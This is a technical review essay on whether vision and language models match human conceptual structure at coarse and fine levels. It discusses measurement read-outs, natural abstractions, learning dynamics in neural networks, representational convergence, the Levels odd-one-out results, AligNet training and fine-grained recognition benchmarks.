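A read-out is the method a researcher uses to get a judgement from a model. The main read-outs for language models are distances between embeddings, the probabilities of words or sentences, and answers to prompts. The same model can get very different scores depending on which read-out is used.

*Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models* (Suresh, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2023) measured how people and an early language model, GPT-3, organise 15 tools and 15 reptiles and amphibians. The three tasks were listing features, choosing among three words, and rating pairs. Among people, the distances between items in one task accounted for 72% to 96% of the variation in distances in another. The match between GPT-3 and people on the same task was 89% for feature lists and 80% for three-word choices, but only 51% for pair ratings.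 Comparing feature lists for broad categories with pair ratings for narrow ones would therefore have shown a large drop caused by the change of task.

To answer a prompt, a model has to report a distinction as well as represent it. To test whether a model distinguishes "is" from "are" after "The keys to the cabinet", a researcher can compare the probabilities it assigns to the two words, or ask it which word should come next. Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, found that measuring probabilities directly generally worked as well as prompting or better. They concluded that failing a prompted test doesn't prove that a model lacks the knowledge.

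The models in both studies are old, and prompting a newer model gave better results than examining its internal state. *Bongard* (2026) describes a model that answered 99.6% of a set of multiple-choice questions correctly, although the internal state that the researchers examined didn't encode the right answer. Cosine similarity, the usual measure for comparing embeddings, was also almost the same for related pairs (about 0.995) as for unrelated ones (about 0.993). A low score from embeddings, such as the typicality scores that Shani and colleagues report, may therefore reflect the way the concept was measured as well as the concept itself.

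Researchers can also stretch and mix an embedding's dimensions to fit human answers before they measure agreement. This raises scores, but a high score is then weak evidence that the model's original representation was like a person's. Avitan and Golan (2025), in *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, used each of 20 image models in turn to generate artificial "human" answers to odd-one-out questions, then fitted all 20 models to those answers. The model that had produced the answers scored highest less than 80% of the time, even with millions of questions.

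### What corrections cannot fix

These measurement effects can't explain why a model scores well below the human ceiling for the same level of detail. *CogGym* (2026) compares models with people on a large set of cognitive tasks. On the text tasks, the human reference value for R² (the share of variation accounted for) is 0.93. Claude Opus 4.7 reached 0.55 and GPT-5.2 reached 0.51, though both models have since been superseded. Noise in the human data can't explain a gap that wide. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) also reports that four image models scored below even the lower bound of the human ceiling, both on their category choices and on a score that included confidence.

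Corrections can also hide disagreement between people. The attenuation formula treats every difference between raters as noise that would average out, but some differences are stable. Suppose half the raters think tall trees are the most typical and the other half think familiar ones are. If there are many raters, splitting them all at random into two groups will produce nearly the same average in each, so the reliability of the average will be close to 1. A model could match that average perfectly and still not describe the concept held by either half.

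Rank correlation also misses disagreement about where to draw a line, because it compares only the order of cases. In an example from Lyu and Thompson, a worker scores five case summaries from 5 to 9, and a model scores them from 1 to 5 in the same order. The rank correlation is perfect, but if 7 or higher is acceptable, the worker accepts three summaries and the model accepts none. For concepts such as harm, where the line falls may matter more than the order.

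### A checklist for the studies that follow

1. What does "fine-grained" mean in the study: narrower categories, typicality or boundary cases?
2. Is there a separate human ceiling for each level, based on the same kind of comparison as the model's score?
3. How spread out are the human judgements at each level, and how many people judged each item?
4. How many options did each question have, and what would guessing score?
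5. Which read-out did the researchers use, did they fit it to human answers, and did it stay the same across levels?
6. Do the raters form groups that disagree consistently?
7. After allowing for all this, is the model still further below the human ceiling at the finer level?

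## Why expect models to learn broad distinctions more reliably than fine ones?

Two theories give some reason to expect less agreement at finer levels. The natural abstraction hypothesis suggests that any learner is likely to pick up broad categories. A mathematical theory of learning in neural networks predicts that a network learns broad distinctions before fine ones. Neither theory implies that agreement must fail at finer levels, and recent attempts to measure whether models converge have led to a dispute over what "fine" means.

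### Natural abstractions

The alignment researcher John Wentworth proposed that very different learners will settle on roughly the same summaries of the world. In *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (2021), Wentworth divides this idea into three claims:

1. For most physical systems, the information that matters far away fits into a summary much smaller than the system itself.
2. These summaries are the concepts people use in everyday thought and language.
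3. A wide variety of learners use approximately the same summaries.

A gear, for example, contains a huge number of atoms, but its angle of rotation is all anyone needs to predict what the rest of the gearbox will do. In a sealed box of gas, collisions soon scramble the information about where each particle started. The collisions leave the total energy, the number of particles and the volume unchanged, so a learner outside the box can learn little else about the gas.

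Wentworth is interested in this because of AI safety, since people care about trees, cars and other people, not directly about the positions of atoms.

Under the hypothesis, how reliably a model learns a category depends on how widely information about it is spread, not directly on its level in a taxonomy. Whether something is a dog affects how it moves, what it eats and how people behave around it, so photographs, stories and vets' bills all contain evidence of the difference. Its breed usually affects fewer things.

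But a lot can also depend on a fine distinction. Two mushrooms may look almost the same, but if one is edible and the other deadly, the difference matters a great deal to a forager. By contrast, very little depends on whether a sponge is a kitchen utensil, so the hypothesis gives us no reason to expect two learners to draw that boundary in the same place.

A learner also needs the right experience. Someone who has never seen snow has no use for the concept of snow, and a model that rarely encounters whippets may never separate them from greyhounds. The hypothesis therefore supports a weak version of premise 2, that learners should agree most reliably on broad categories. Their agreement on fine ones should depend on what they have encountered and what they need to predict.

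In the main published critique, from 2023, Lawrence Chan, Leon Lang and Erik Jenner accept that some abstractions are far more useful than others but argue that the mathematics doesn't yet support the larger claims. The theorems cover only information that survives over an infinite distance, while the concepts people use depend on information that matters at middle distances. The speed of a gear, for example, matters to someone standing next to it but not to someone in another galaxy. At middle distances, summaries might fall into separate levels or change gradually from one to the next. If they change gradually, two learners could easily settle on slightly different fine categories.

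The results also depend on how we describe a system. For example, if two particles are always on the same side of a line, we can learn something about one particle's position from the other's. This overlap in information can disappear if we instead record their midpoint and the distance between them. Wentworth replied that physical influences are local, and that this strongly favours some descriptions over others.

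Wentworth also accepted the objection that the theorems measure how much information a system has but not the form it takes. An encrypted file contains the same information as the original but is useless without the key. Two learners could likewise hold the same information about dogs in forms that are very hard to translate into each other. The critics also worried that nobody had run a major experiment almost two years after Wentworth announced a project to test the hypothesis.

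### A network that learns broad patterns first

*A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2018) gives a more precise reason to expect models to learn broad distinctions first. It studies a simple network that receives an item, such as a canary, and predicts its properties, such as flying. The network has two layers of adjustable connections and only adds and multiplies. A single layer could compute everything this network can, but two layers learn differently, and the paper calculates exactly how.

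Here is a small world of four items and seven properties, adapted from their example:

| | Grows | Moves | Has roots | Flies | Swims | Has bark | Has petals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canary | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Salmon | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Oak | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Rose | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Singular value decomposition splits such a table into independent patterns. Each pattern links a grouping of the items to the properties that go with it, and has a strength, called its singular value.

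We can find this table's singular values by counting shared properties. The canary has three properties and shares two of them with the salmon and one with each plant. For the pattern common to all four items, we add these counts and take the square root, which gives √(3 + 2 + 1 + 1) = √7, or 2.65. For animal against plant, we subtract the plants' counts, which gives √(3 + 2 − 1 − 1) = √3, or 1.73. For canary against salmon, we leave out the plants and get √(3 − 2) = 1. The singular value for oak against rose is also 1.

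Saxe and colleagues show that the two-layer network learns a pattern of strength s in a time of about

t = (τ/s) × ln(s/ε)

Here τ sets the unit of time, and ε is a small number that stands for both the pattern's strength in the untrained network and the error we will accept at the end. In a network with one layer, the time is τ × ln(s/ε), without the division by s. With ε at 0.01, the times in units of τ are:

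| Pattern | Singular value | Two layers | One layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common to all items | 2.65 | 2.1 | 5.6 |
| Animal or plant | 1.73 | 3.0 | 5.2 |
| Canary or salmon | 1.00 | 4.6 | 4.6 |
| Oak or rose | 1.00 | 4.6 | 4.6 |

The two-layer network learns to tell animals from plants in about two-thirds of the time it needs to tell a canary from a salmon. The one-layer network learns everything at about the same time. The difference arises because each layer learns a pattern faster when the other already represents some of it, so learning part of a strong pattern speeds up learning the rest.

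Learning a broad distinction can temporarily make the network's prediction about a particular item worse. Suppose each stage finishes before the next begins. The network first predicts the average for every item, so its score for "a salmon flies" is 0.25. Once it separates animals from plants, the score rises to 0.5, because half the animals in its training data fly. The score falls to 0 only when the network learns to separate the canary from the salmon. Saxe and colleagues compare such errors to false beliefs that children can hold for a while, like the belief that worms have bones.

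If training stopped just before that last stage, the network would separate animals from plants perfectly but treat canaries and salmon as the same thing. This is the pattern premise 2 describes, but in a network that hasn't finished learning.

The result also holds beyond this one table. Saxe and colleagues analysed data in which properties pass down a branching tree and occasionally change, as in evolution, and the broader branches again had the larger singular values. In an earlier simulation, a more complicated network also separated animals from plants first, then birds from fish and trees from flowers, and finally the individual items. The main axes of language models' embeddings also separate coarse branches before finer ones, though this doesn't show the order in which the models learned them.

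### Fine patterns can come later, never or first

In the example, the network eventually learns every pattern completely, so the order of learning can't by itself explain why a fully trained model would disagree with people about fine distinctions. A model that disagrees must have either missed some fine patterns or learned different ones.

A network can miss a small category if the data are noisy. Saxe and colleagues define a category's coherence as

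C = (p − q)² / [q(1 − q)] × (members × features) / √(all items × all features)

Here p is the chance that a member has one of the category's characteristic features, and q is the chance that an item outside the category has such a feature. If C is 1 or less, the network never learns the category.

In a world of 1,000 items and 1,600 features, suppose a category's features appear in all its members and in half of the other items. The first part of the formula is then 1. With 40 members and 40 features, C is about 1.26, and the network learns the category. With 30 of each, C is 0.71, which is too low for the network to learn it. But if those 30 features appear in only a tenth of the other items, C rises to 6.4, which is enough. The network is therefore likely to miss a narrow category mainly when its features are common elsewhere.

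The training task can also remove the advantage of broad patterns. If the network in our example only had to give each item's own name, the four items would have nothing in common in the answers. All four singular values would be 1, and the network would learn every distinction at the same speed. (The theory ignores similarities between the inputs, so a real image network might still find some distinctions easier than others.)

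A task can even make a network learn the fine distinction first. Suppose we add a property to the original table that scores the canary +1, the salmon −1 and both plants 0. The strength of the canary–salmon pattern rises from 1 to 1.73, the same as the animal–plant pattern. If mistakes on this property count more, so that the scores are effectively +2 and −2, the canary–salmon pattern has a strength of 3 and the network learns it before anything else. Saxe and colleagues show more generally that subordinate categories gain the advantage when they are made up of opposites. We should therefore expect a model trained to identify bird species to be better at some fine distinctions than a model trained to describe animals in general.

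The theory also fits premise 1 less well than it seems to. In an ordinary hierarchy, it favours the broadest categories, such as "animal", over basic ones, such as "dog". But Pedrotti and colleagues found that language models were much worse at choosing superordinate (broader) categories than basic ones. Saxe and colleagues point out that people's advantage with basic categories appears mostly in naming tasks, where the frequency of a name may help. Word frequency could also help models that learn from text, since people write "dog" far more often than "mammal".

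Some patterns don't belong to any level of the taxonomy. Being male or female, for example, links animals from many branches. The network can learn such a cross-cutting category as a separate pattern, and its strength depends on how many items and properties it involves. This would matter if the distinctions human values depend on mostly cut across taxonomies.

### Do models converge on the same representation?

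Two networks that learn the same patterns may still represent them differently. Saxe and colleagues trained pairs of simple networks on the same data. Pairs that started with large random connection strengths gave the same answers but represented the similarities between items differently. When the starting strengths were small, the two networks represented those similarities almost identically, although their individual neurons behaved differently.

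In 2024, Minyoung Huh and three colleagues proposed that real networks converge toward a shared representation of reality as they grow and are trained on more data, whether they learn from images, text or something else. They called this the Platonic representation hypothesis, after Plato's idea that the things we see are shadows of ideal forms. The hypothesis resembles Wentworth's third claim but is easier to test, because many trained models are available to compare.

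Much of the evidence came from a measure called mutual nearest neighbours, which was computed on 1,024 Wikipedia images and their captions. An image model turns each image into an embedding, and a language model does the same with each caption. For each image, the measure finds the ten images with the closest embeddings, then the ten captions with embeddings closest to that of the image's own caption. The score is the fraction of those ten captions that belong to the ten images, so three matches give a score of 0.3. The final score is the average over all 1,024 pairs, and unrelated models would score about 0.01.

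*Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) repeated this test with many more candidates. With 1,024 items, an image model and a language model scored 0.135, meaning they shared between one and two of their ten nearest neighbours on average. With 15 million, they scored 0.008, or fewer than one neighbour in a hundred. The score for the single nearest neighbour alone fell from 0.058 to 0.001.

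A small collection contains few close matches, so if it has only a handful of cars, the image model and the language model will both pair a car with another car. In a collection of millions, the image model can find a car photographed from the same angle, while the language model finds a caption about the same make of car. Both choices are sensible, but the measure counts them as a disagreement.

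A larger collection makes the test harder for any two models, so we should compare the fall in score with a baseline, like the human ceiling. Koepke and colleagues used pairs of models that work with the same kind of data as their baseline. As a Wikipedia collection grew to a million items, the single-neighbour score fell by at most half for two image models or two language models, but about fiftyfold for an image model and a language model. Replacing the captions with descriptions of around 500 words raised the scores but didn't stop the fall.

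But agreement stayed stable when the neighbourhood grew in proportion to the collection. One per cent of 1,024 items is about ten neighbours, and one per cent of 15 million is 150,000. The models still agreed to some extent about which large region an item belonged to, but far less about which items were closest to it.

### Two meanings of "local"

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) argue in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that models converge on local relationships, meaning which items are near which, and that much of the evidence for convergence on a larger scale is an artefact. This seems to contradict the claim that models learn broad distinctions more reliably than fine ones.

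Similarity scores between models can be too high for two reasons. Some measures of overall similarity give unrelated embeddings a positive score, which grows with the number of dimensions. Researchers also often compare every layer of one model with every layer of another and report the best match. Larger models have more layers to compare, so a high score by chance is more likely.

To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues shuffle the captions so that each image has the wrong one, then repeat the whole comparison, including the search for the best layers. They do this 200 times and use roughly the top 5% of the shuffled scores to set a threshold:

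calibrated score = (observed score − threshold) / (1 − threshold)

Anything below the threshold counts as 0. For example, if two models score 0.40 and the threshold is 0.25, the calibrated score is 0.15/0.75, or 0.20.

Across 204 pairs of image and language models, a common measure of overall similarity rose with the language model's ability, with a correlation of 0.86 before calibration but only 0.45 after it. The correlation for mutual nearest neighbours stayed near 0.85 after calibration, so better language models really did share more neighbours with image models.

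But Gröger and colleagues used ten neighbours out of 1,024 items. Koepke and colleagues reply that this is about one per cent of the collection, and that they also found stable agreement in neighbourhoods that broad. In a collection of a million items, the link between a language model's ability and its agreement with an image model disappeared when they used ten neighbours and returned when they used one per cent. The two sets of results are compatible because the agreement that calibration shows isn't due to chance can still be mostly coarse, as the larger collections show it is.

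A defender of convergence could still object to the measure, because an image can have many good captions and a caption can fit many images. When Koepke and colleagues increased the number of images per caption to 12, the ten-neighbour score fell from 0.119 to 0.012, although two measures of overall similarity barely changed. They accept that this fall is a limitation of the measure. Their comparisons between models of the same kind are better evidence, but those models had the advantage of identical inputs. An image model and a language model can disagree because a photograph shows a car's angle and its caption doesn't mention it.

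Koepke and colleagues therefore give good evidence that image and language models organise details differently, but their neighbour scores don't show that either kind of model is bad at fine concepts. In the car example, a person might choose either neighbour, depending on whether they wanted a similar photograph or a similar car.

Agreement between image and language models also varies a lot from image to image. Hosseini, Cheung and colleagues (2026), in *Modulating Cross-Modal Convergence with Single-Stimulus, Intra-Modal Dispersion*, fitted the embeddings of four image models together and measured how far apart the models placed each image. Image and language models agreed up to twice as well on the images that the image models placed consistently. The study used the same 1,024 Wikipedia pairs, so it also concerns broad neighbourhoods, but it suggests that an average score for a whole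 collection can hide large differences between items at a similar level of detail.

### Agreement within a class

Koepke and colleagues also tested fine structure with photographs from ImageNet, a collection sorted into 1,000 classes, some as narrow as a breed of dog. They calculated the distance between every two photographs in an image model, did the same for the photographs' descriptions in a language model, and took the rank correlation between the two lists of distances. They then compared the result with how well image models agree with one another:

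| Distances compared | Image–language agreement as a share of agreement between image models |
|---|---|
| Between photographs from all classes | 51–58% |
| Between photographs in the same class | 77–85% |
| Between the averages of whole classes | About 84% |

I calculated the last figure from their scores of 0.79 for image and language models and 0.94 for the weakest pair of image models.

Relative to how well image models agreed with each other, image and language models in Koepke and colleagues' study agreed about as well within classes as between whole classes, and much less well on the full set of photographs. These figures don't support the paper's conclusion that the gap is largest for the finest structure, if "finest" means differences within a class.

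The score on the full set is a poor guide to similarity judgments within a class. With 1,000 classes of equal size, only about one pair of photographs in 1,000 comes from the same class. Almost all of the score therefore depends on comparisons between classes, such as whether a photograph of a beagle is closer to a particular photograph of a teapot or to one of a truck. People may have no firm opinion about such comparisons, which have little to do with whether a model can tell beagles from other dogs.

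They also found that agreement fell when they included finer detail. The rank correlation for individual photographs was 0.75 when they kept only the three strongest axes of variation in each model, and 0.55 when they kept all of them. Each model ordered the extra detail consistently, so it wasn't just noise. But when they averaged the photographs in each class first, adding the detail lowered agreement by only 0.05 to 0.08. Much of the disagreement therefore seems to be about individual photographs rather than kinds of thing.

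The within-class percentages also need some caution, because they may be measured against a lower ceiling and because the researchers searched for the best-matching layers separately for the within-class test. The percentages still cast doubt on a steady decline from broad distinctions to fine ones.

### Models can agree with one another and not with people

The order within classes was very similar across six language models, with rank correlations between 0.94 and 0.98. Fine structure is evidently not unique to each language model.

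However, all six models read the same descriptions, and no person judged the photographs. Language models also learn from much of the same text, so they could differ from people's judgements in the same ways. If most descriptions of dogs mention colour and few mention temperament, several models might group dogs by colour while an experienced owner groups them by temperament. The models would then agree almost perfectly with one another but poorly with the owner.

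In the theory of Saxe and colleagues, what a network learns depends on which patterns are strong in its data. A distinction that is strong in people's lives can be weak in text or photographs. More training on the same data would bring models closer to the patterns in that data, but not necessarily closer to people.

In *Seeing Through Words, Speaking Through Pixels*, He, Trott and Khosla (2025) used 1,000 cases in which people had seen two images generated from the same prompt and chosen the one they preferred. The researchers tested how well a simple formula could predict an image model's embeddings of the images from a language model's embeddings of the prompts, and the reverse. Predictions were better for the preferred images with every pair of models, which the researchers interpret as sensitivity to fine distinctions.

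But they compared the preferred images as a group with the rejected ones, and didn't check whether the models favoured the same image as people in each pair. The difference between the two images could also be broad. If the prompt asks for a dog on a beach and one image has no dog, people and models can both favour the other image without making any fine distinction.

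## Do image models agree with people about fine distinctions?

Most image models tell everyday categories apart about as well as people do, but they agree with people less about similarity. Many models match people's judgments less closely when comparing a dog, a truck and a teapot than when comparing three beagles, which is the opposite of what premise 2 predicts.

### How the Levels test works

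The best evidence comes from Levels, an odd-one-out test in a study that Muttenthaler and colleagues first posted in 2024 and published in *Nature* in 2025. The photographs come from ImageNet, whose 1,000 classes include so many dog breeds and bird species that random sampling would put too many of them in the test. The researchers therefore merged the classes into 717 broader categories, with all dogs in one, and sampled evenly from those.

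A fine triplet might show three beagles, while a class-boundary triplet might show two beagles and a teapot. A coarse triplet shows three different categories, such as a dog, a truck and a teapot. Because all dogs count as one category, no triplet compares breeds.

The researchers recruited 473 adults online. Each judged 330 triplets, and five people judged each triplet. They took a median of 2.0 seconds on class-boundary triplets, 3.1 on fine ones and 3.3 on coarse ones. For each model, the researchers found the two photographs with the most similar embeddings and took the third as the model's odd one out. They counted the model's answer as correct if it matched the majority of the five people.

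The human ceiling is how often each person agrees with the majority of the other four, averaged over all five people. A model can score above this ceiling. If four people agree on every triplet and the fifth always disagrees with them, the ceiling is 80%, but a model that always matches the four scores 100%.

### Agreement peaks at the category boundary

Because the ceilings differ, the table shows in brackets each model's above-chance agreement as a share of people's. For example, the model DINOv2 scored 24.0 points above chance on coarse triplets and people scored 28.6 above, so the share is 0.84. The scores come from the detailed results of Muttenthaler and colleagues.

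| Model | What it learned from | Coarse | Fine | Class boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | Photographs with class labels | 36.1% (0.10) | 46.0% (0.39) | 88.7% (0.99) |
| ViT-L, a larger ViT-B | Photographs with class labels | 35.5% (0.07) | 40.8% (0.23) | 93.7% (1.08) |
| CapPa | Writing captions | 43.0% (0.34) | 49.4% (0.49) | 70.4% (0.66) |
| SigLIP | Matching images to captions | 46.9% (0.47) | 53.4% (0.62) | 82.0% (0.87) |
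| DINOv1 | Photographs without labels | 52.4% (0.67) | 62.9% (0.91) | 90.1% (1.02) |
| DINOv2 | More photographs without labels | 57.4% (0.84) | 57.7% (0.75) | 89.7% (1.01) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Images and text | 61.3% (0.98) | 61.3% (0.86) | 89.9% (1.01) |
| Human ceiling | | 61.9% | 65.9% | 89.2% |

Every model agrees with people most at the class boundary. This supports premise 1, at least for telling clearly different categories apart. Agreement falls for both finer and coarser distinctions. Relative to people, DINOv2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro are weaker on fine triplets, while the other five models are weaker on coarse ones.

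Gemini's raw scores on coarse and fine triplets are identical, so the difference appears only when we allow for the ceilings. Gemini answered a written prompt, whereas the other models' answers came from their embeddings. Google has since replaced this Gemini model with newer ones.

Restriction of range doesn't explain the poor coarse scores, because it lowers agreement on narrow sets, not broad ones. Muttenthaler and colleagues also tested seven models on older similarity ratings for one mixed set of objects and five sets from single domains, such as animals or furniture. Five of the seven models had higher rank correlations with people within domains than on the mixed set. DINOv1's correlation was 0.47 within domains and 0.30 on the mixed set.

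Models and people also differed in which triplets were hard for them. On coarse and fine triplets, a model's uncertainty was almost unrelated to the time people took to answer. On class-boundary triplets, the rank correlation between the two was 0.21 to 0.43.

Muttenthaler and colleagues conclude that models capture the similarities between close relatives, such as dog breeds, but not broader relations, such as those between dogs and fish. The coarse scores support the claim that models miss broader relations. The claim about close relatives needs other evidence, because Levels doesn't compare breeds and the researchers themselves call most of the fine scores poor.

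### What a classifier has no reason to learn

The way a model learns could explain why it does well at boundaries but poorly on both sides of them. The two ViT models learned to match photographs to ImageNet's labels. If the photograph shows a beagle, "poodle" is as wrong as "teapot", so the network never learns from the labels that dogs belong together. Saxe and colleagues' theory likewise predicts that a network that only has to give each item's own name finds no broad patterns in its answers.

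Having many similar classes could make this worse. To separate beagles from other hounds, the network has to exaggerate small differences between animals that people would group together. Training also encourages it to ignore differences between beagles, because they all need the same label. This would sharpen the boundaries between classes but distort similarity both between and within them.

A comparison between ViT-B and DINOv1 supports this explanation. The two have the same basic design and were trained on ImageNet photographs, but DINOv1 was trained without the labels. They did about equally well on class-boundary triplets, but DINOv1 scored about 16 points higher than ViT-B on coarse triplets and 17 points higher on fine ones. Larger classifiers also did worse on fine triplets. The smallest of three versions scored 51.3% and the largest 40.8%, although the largest was slightly better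 at class boundaries.

The evidence on the number of classes is weaker. Muttenthaler and colleagues compared four older network designs trained on either ImageNet or Ecoset, which has only 565 classes, chosen to be closer to everyday categories. On coarse triplets, the Ecoset networks averaged 44% and the ImageNet networks 40%, as we would expect if having many similar classes distorts broad similarity. On class-boundary triplets, the Ecoset networks averaged 63% and the ImageNet networks 72%. However, this test used ImageNet photographs, which probably helped the ImageNet networks.

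The ImageNet networks agreed with people better in only six of the twelve comparisons, so these results don't settle whether having more classes improves agreement. The researchers, however, say that the ImageNet networks did better in most settings, and think that having more classes is the likely reason.

### Training models on human similarity judgements

Muttenthaler and colleagues also tried to repair the disagreement with a method called AligNet. People can't judge enough triplets to retrain a large model, so the method uses one model to imitate people and then generate training data for others. It has three steps:

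1. The researchers took a large version of SigLIP as the "teacher" and adjusted its embeddings to predict human odd-one-out choices. They used 4.7 million judgements of 1,854 objects. The adjustment stretches and mixes the embedding's dimensions, with a penalty that helps to keep close neighbours close. It raised the teacher's accuracy on these objects from 44.2% to 61.7%, against a human ceiling of 66.7%.
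2. They sorted ImageNet photographs into 500 clusters using the teacher's embeddings. They then made ten million triplets, each with two photographs from one cluster and one from another, and recorded how likely the teacher thought each possible answer was.
3. They trained other models, the "students", to reproduce those probabilities. This is called distillation.

The probabilities tell a student how close a decision was. If the teacher's similarity scores for the three pairs in a triplet are 2, 1 and 0, the standard conversion gives them probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 of being the most alike. The student's error is

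error = Σ p × ln(p/q)

where p is the teacher's probability for a pair and q is the student's. A student that finds all three pairs equally similar has an error of 0.27, which falls to 0 as its probabilities approach the teacher's. A second penalty stops the student from changing too much, so that it keeps most of what it already knew.

The researchers also trained students on an unadjusted teacher, because copying a good teacher might help even if the teacher had never learned from people. The table shows the share of above-chance human agreement for two students.

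| | Coarse | Fine | Class boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B before training | 0.10 | 0.39 | 0.99 |
| ViT-B with the unadjusted teacher | 0.80 | 0.73 | 1.04 |
| ViT-B with AligNet | 1.20 | 0.82 | 1.09 |
| DINOv2 before training | 0.84 | 0.75 | 1.01 |
| DINOv2 with the unadjusted teacher | 0.56 | 0.67 | 0.99 |
| DINOv2 with AligNet | 1.23 | 0.89 | 1.08 |

All seven students improved more on coarse triplets than on fine ones, and DINOv1 didn't improve on fine triplets at all. Much of ViT-B's improvement came from copying a better model, since it improved a lot even with the teacher that hadn't learned from people. DINOv2, a stronger model to begin with, improved only when the teacher had learned from people.

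The changes also make sense for particular animals. Before training, ViT-B placed lizards near some plants and fruits with similar textures, colours or backgrounds. Afterwards, it placed them near other animals.

After training with AligNet, every student reached 1.13 to 1.23 times human agreement on coarse triplets but 0.79 to 0.91 times on fine ones. This is much closer to the pattern that premise 2 describes. But AligNet's human judgements came from triplets of randomly chosen objects, with one photograph of each, so people almost never compared things of the same kind. The remaining gap may exist because the models had little chance to learn fine distinctions from people. Training a teacher on human judgements within categories would be a good way to test this.

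The results for individual domains suggest the same thing. AligNet improved agreement with people about animals and cars but made no clear difference for fruit, furniture or vegetables. The researchers suspect this is because animals and vehicles were more common among the objects people had judged.

### Recognising species, breeds and products

Tests of vision-language models, which answer questions about images, cover the subordinate distinctions that Levels leaves out. These tests usually measure whether a model labels images correctly, not whether it judges similarity as people do.

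*Benchmarking Large Vision-Language Models on Fine-Grained Image Tasks* presents 1.01 million questions about subjects such as birds, dogs, cars and aircraft. Models became less reliable as the categories got narrower. To find out why, the researchers tested the image representations directly, for example by checking whether photographs of the same species had similar representations. If a model separates two species in its representations but gives the wrong name, the problem is with its words or knowledge rather than its vision.

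Models had more trouble understanding what aerial and satellite images showed than telling them apart. Some models that can also generate images distinguished categories well but left out a category's defining features when asked to draw it. Models trained to match images with text separated fine categories better than models trained to generate text. Levels found the same pattern, with SigLIP (trained to match) beating CapPa (trained to generate text) on all three kinds of triplet.

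A vision-language model can fail to use information that its image component provides. *Understanding the Fine-Grained Knowledge Capabilities of Vision-Language Models* tested 15 fairly small models on ImageNet classes, flowers, pets and food. Each question had five options, and the researchers chose the four wrong ones to be as confusing as possible. Molmo scored 68.4%, but its image component scored 86.7% when the researchers matched the component's representations directly to the labels. Even the best model was 4.6 points behind its image component.

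Some of this gap depends on training. In separate experiments, the researchers trained the language component as well as the link between the two components while the model learned to describe images. This raised fine-grained scores by 5.5 points compared with training only the link, without lowering scores on general questions. General test scores are also a poor predictor of fine-grained recognition. Two models both scored nearly 48% on general tests, but one scored 77.3% on the fine-grained questions and the other 58.1%.

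A model's accuracy can depend as much on the format of a question as on the category. In *Towards Fine-Grained Recognition with Large Visual Language Models*, Pang, Chen and colleagues (2025) used photographs from 859 categories and wrote questions that a model could answer only by recognising the subject. For a photograph of a great crested flycatcher, for example, the model had to say what the bird mainly eats. GPT-4o, which OpenAI has since replaced, was nearly perfect on multiple-choice questions about such categories but scored only 60% to 75% on the open-ended ones.

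The scoring of open-ended answers also gives partial credit for some broad names. If the photograph shows a Boeing 737-600, "Boeing 737" gets one of two points for recognition, while "Boeing 737-200" gets none. A model that always answers one step too broadly can therefore get half the recognition points without making any fine distinctions.

In these studies, at least some models had trouble with narrow categories, but this only weakly supports premise 2. The correct answers come from a taxonomy, and most people couldn't name 102 kinds of flower either. A model that calls a rare flower "a flower" is marked wrong for an answer that most people would also give. To test agreement, researchers would have to ask people the same questions.

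### Which name does a model choose?

A model that knows the word "beagle" may still call the animal a dog. Sawyer and colleagues counted how often two small models used basic-level names, such as "dog". They also tested whether the models would name things differently in an expert role, as bird and dog experts do in their own fields. The prompt asked the model to give the word for an expert on the photograph's main subject, say that it was such an expert, and then describe the subject in as few words as possible.

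Basic-level names fell from 60% to 54% of answers in Llama 3.2 and from 52% to 49% in Molmo. Sawyer and colleagues conclude that these models show the human effect of expertise. The change is in the same direction as in people, but it is far smaller than the one Tanaka and Taylor found in bird experts, who used the species name for most birds.

It also isn't clear that the models' names became narrower. The researchers only matched words, so "animal", "beagle" and a mistake would all count as avoiding "dog", while "desk chair" would count as basic because it contains "chair". Answers were also limited to 30 tokens (words or parts of words), and the statement about being an expert used some of them, so some answers may have ended before the model named the object. Sorting the answers into broader names, narrower names and errors would show whether the expert role had the effect the researchers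 describe.

### Correct labels without human similarity

A model can be very good at telling classes apart and still disagree with people about which members of a class are alike and which classes are related. Before AligNet, ViT-L had the highest class-boundary score of any model but the lowest scores on both coarse and fine triplets.

The two abilities are related, though. Muttenthaler and colleagues tested whether AligNet helped models learn new labels from a single example of each class. Accuracy rose in 32 of 40 combinations of model and image collection. On breeds of cats and dogs, DINOv2's accuracy rose to 2.7 times its earlier level. Using the unadjusted teacher gave most of the same average benefit, so human judgements explain only part of it. Still, a model that arranges photographs sensibly can learn a fine distinction from very few examples, even without training on human judgements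 about that distinction.

People and networks can also reach the same labels using different features. Qiu and Leong (2026), in *Feature, Alignment, and Supervision in Category Learning*, taught invented categories to 24 children aged five to seven and to a small image network. Each category was defined by size, shape or pattern. When all the examples were labelled and made the relevant feature easy to spot, the children scored 96% to 100% and the network scored 80% to 90%.

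The children and the network differed clearly only when other features varied in ways that hid the relevant one. With the same number of labels, the children scored 90% on categories defined by shape and 48% on those defined by size, while the network scored 60% on shape and 100% on size.

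## Do language models agree with people about the inner structure of categories?

A language model can classify robins and penguins as birds without treating the robin as the more typical bird. Scores for how closely language models match people's typicality judgements range from near zero to about 0.7, depending largely on how researchers get a judgement from the model and which people they compare it with. There is much less evidence about subordinate categories, such as kinds of dog or fir.

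### Typicality ratings from the 1970s

The low scores come from the study by Shani and colleagues, which appeared at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026. They digitised three classic sets of human ratings, two from Eleanor Rosch (1973 and 1975) and one from Michael McCloskey and Sam Glucksberg (1978), with 1,049 items in 34 categories. Raters considered an orange a very good example of a fruit and a squash a poor one.

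To test whether models group words into the same categories as people, the researchers took each word's embedding from more than 40 models. They then ran k-means, an algorithm that groups nearby points, to produce as many clusters as there were human categories. They took embeddings from each model's input layer, where a word has the same "static" embedding in every sentence, and from its later layers, after giving it a sentence such as "This is a robin."

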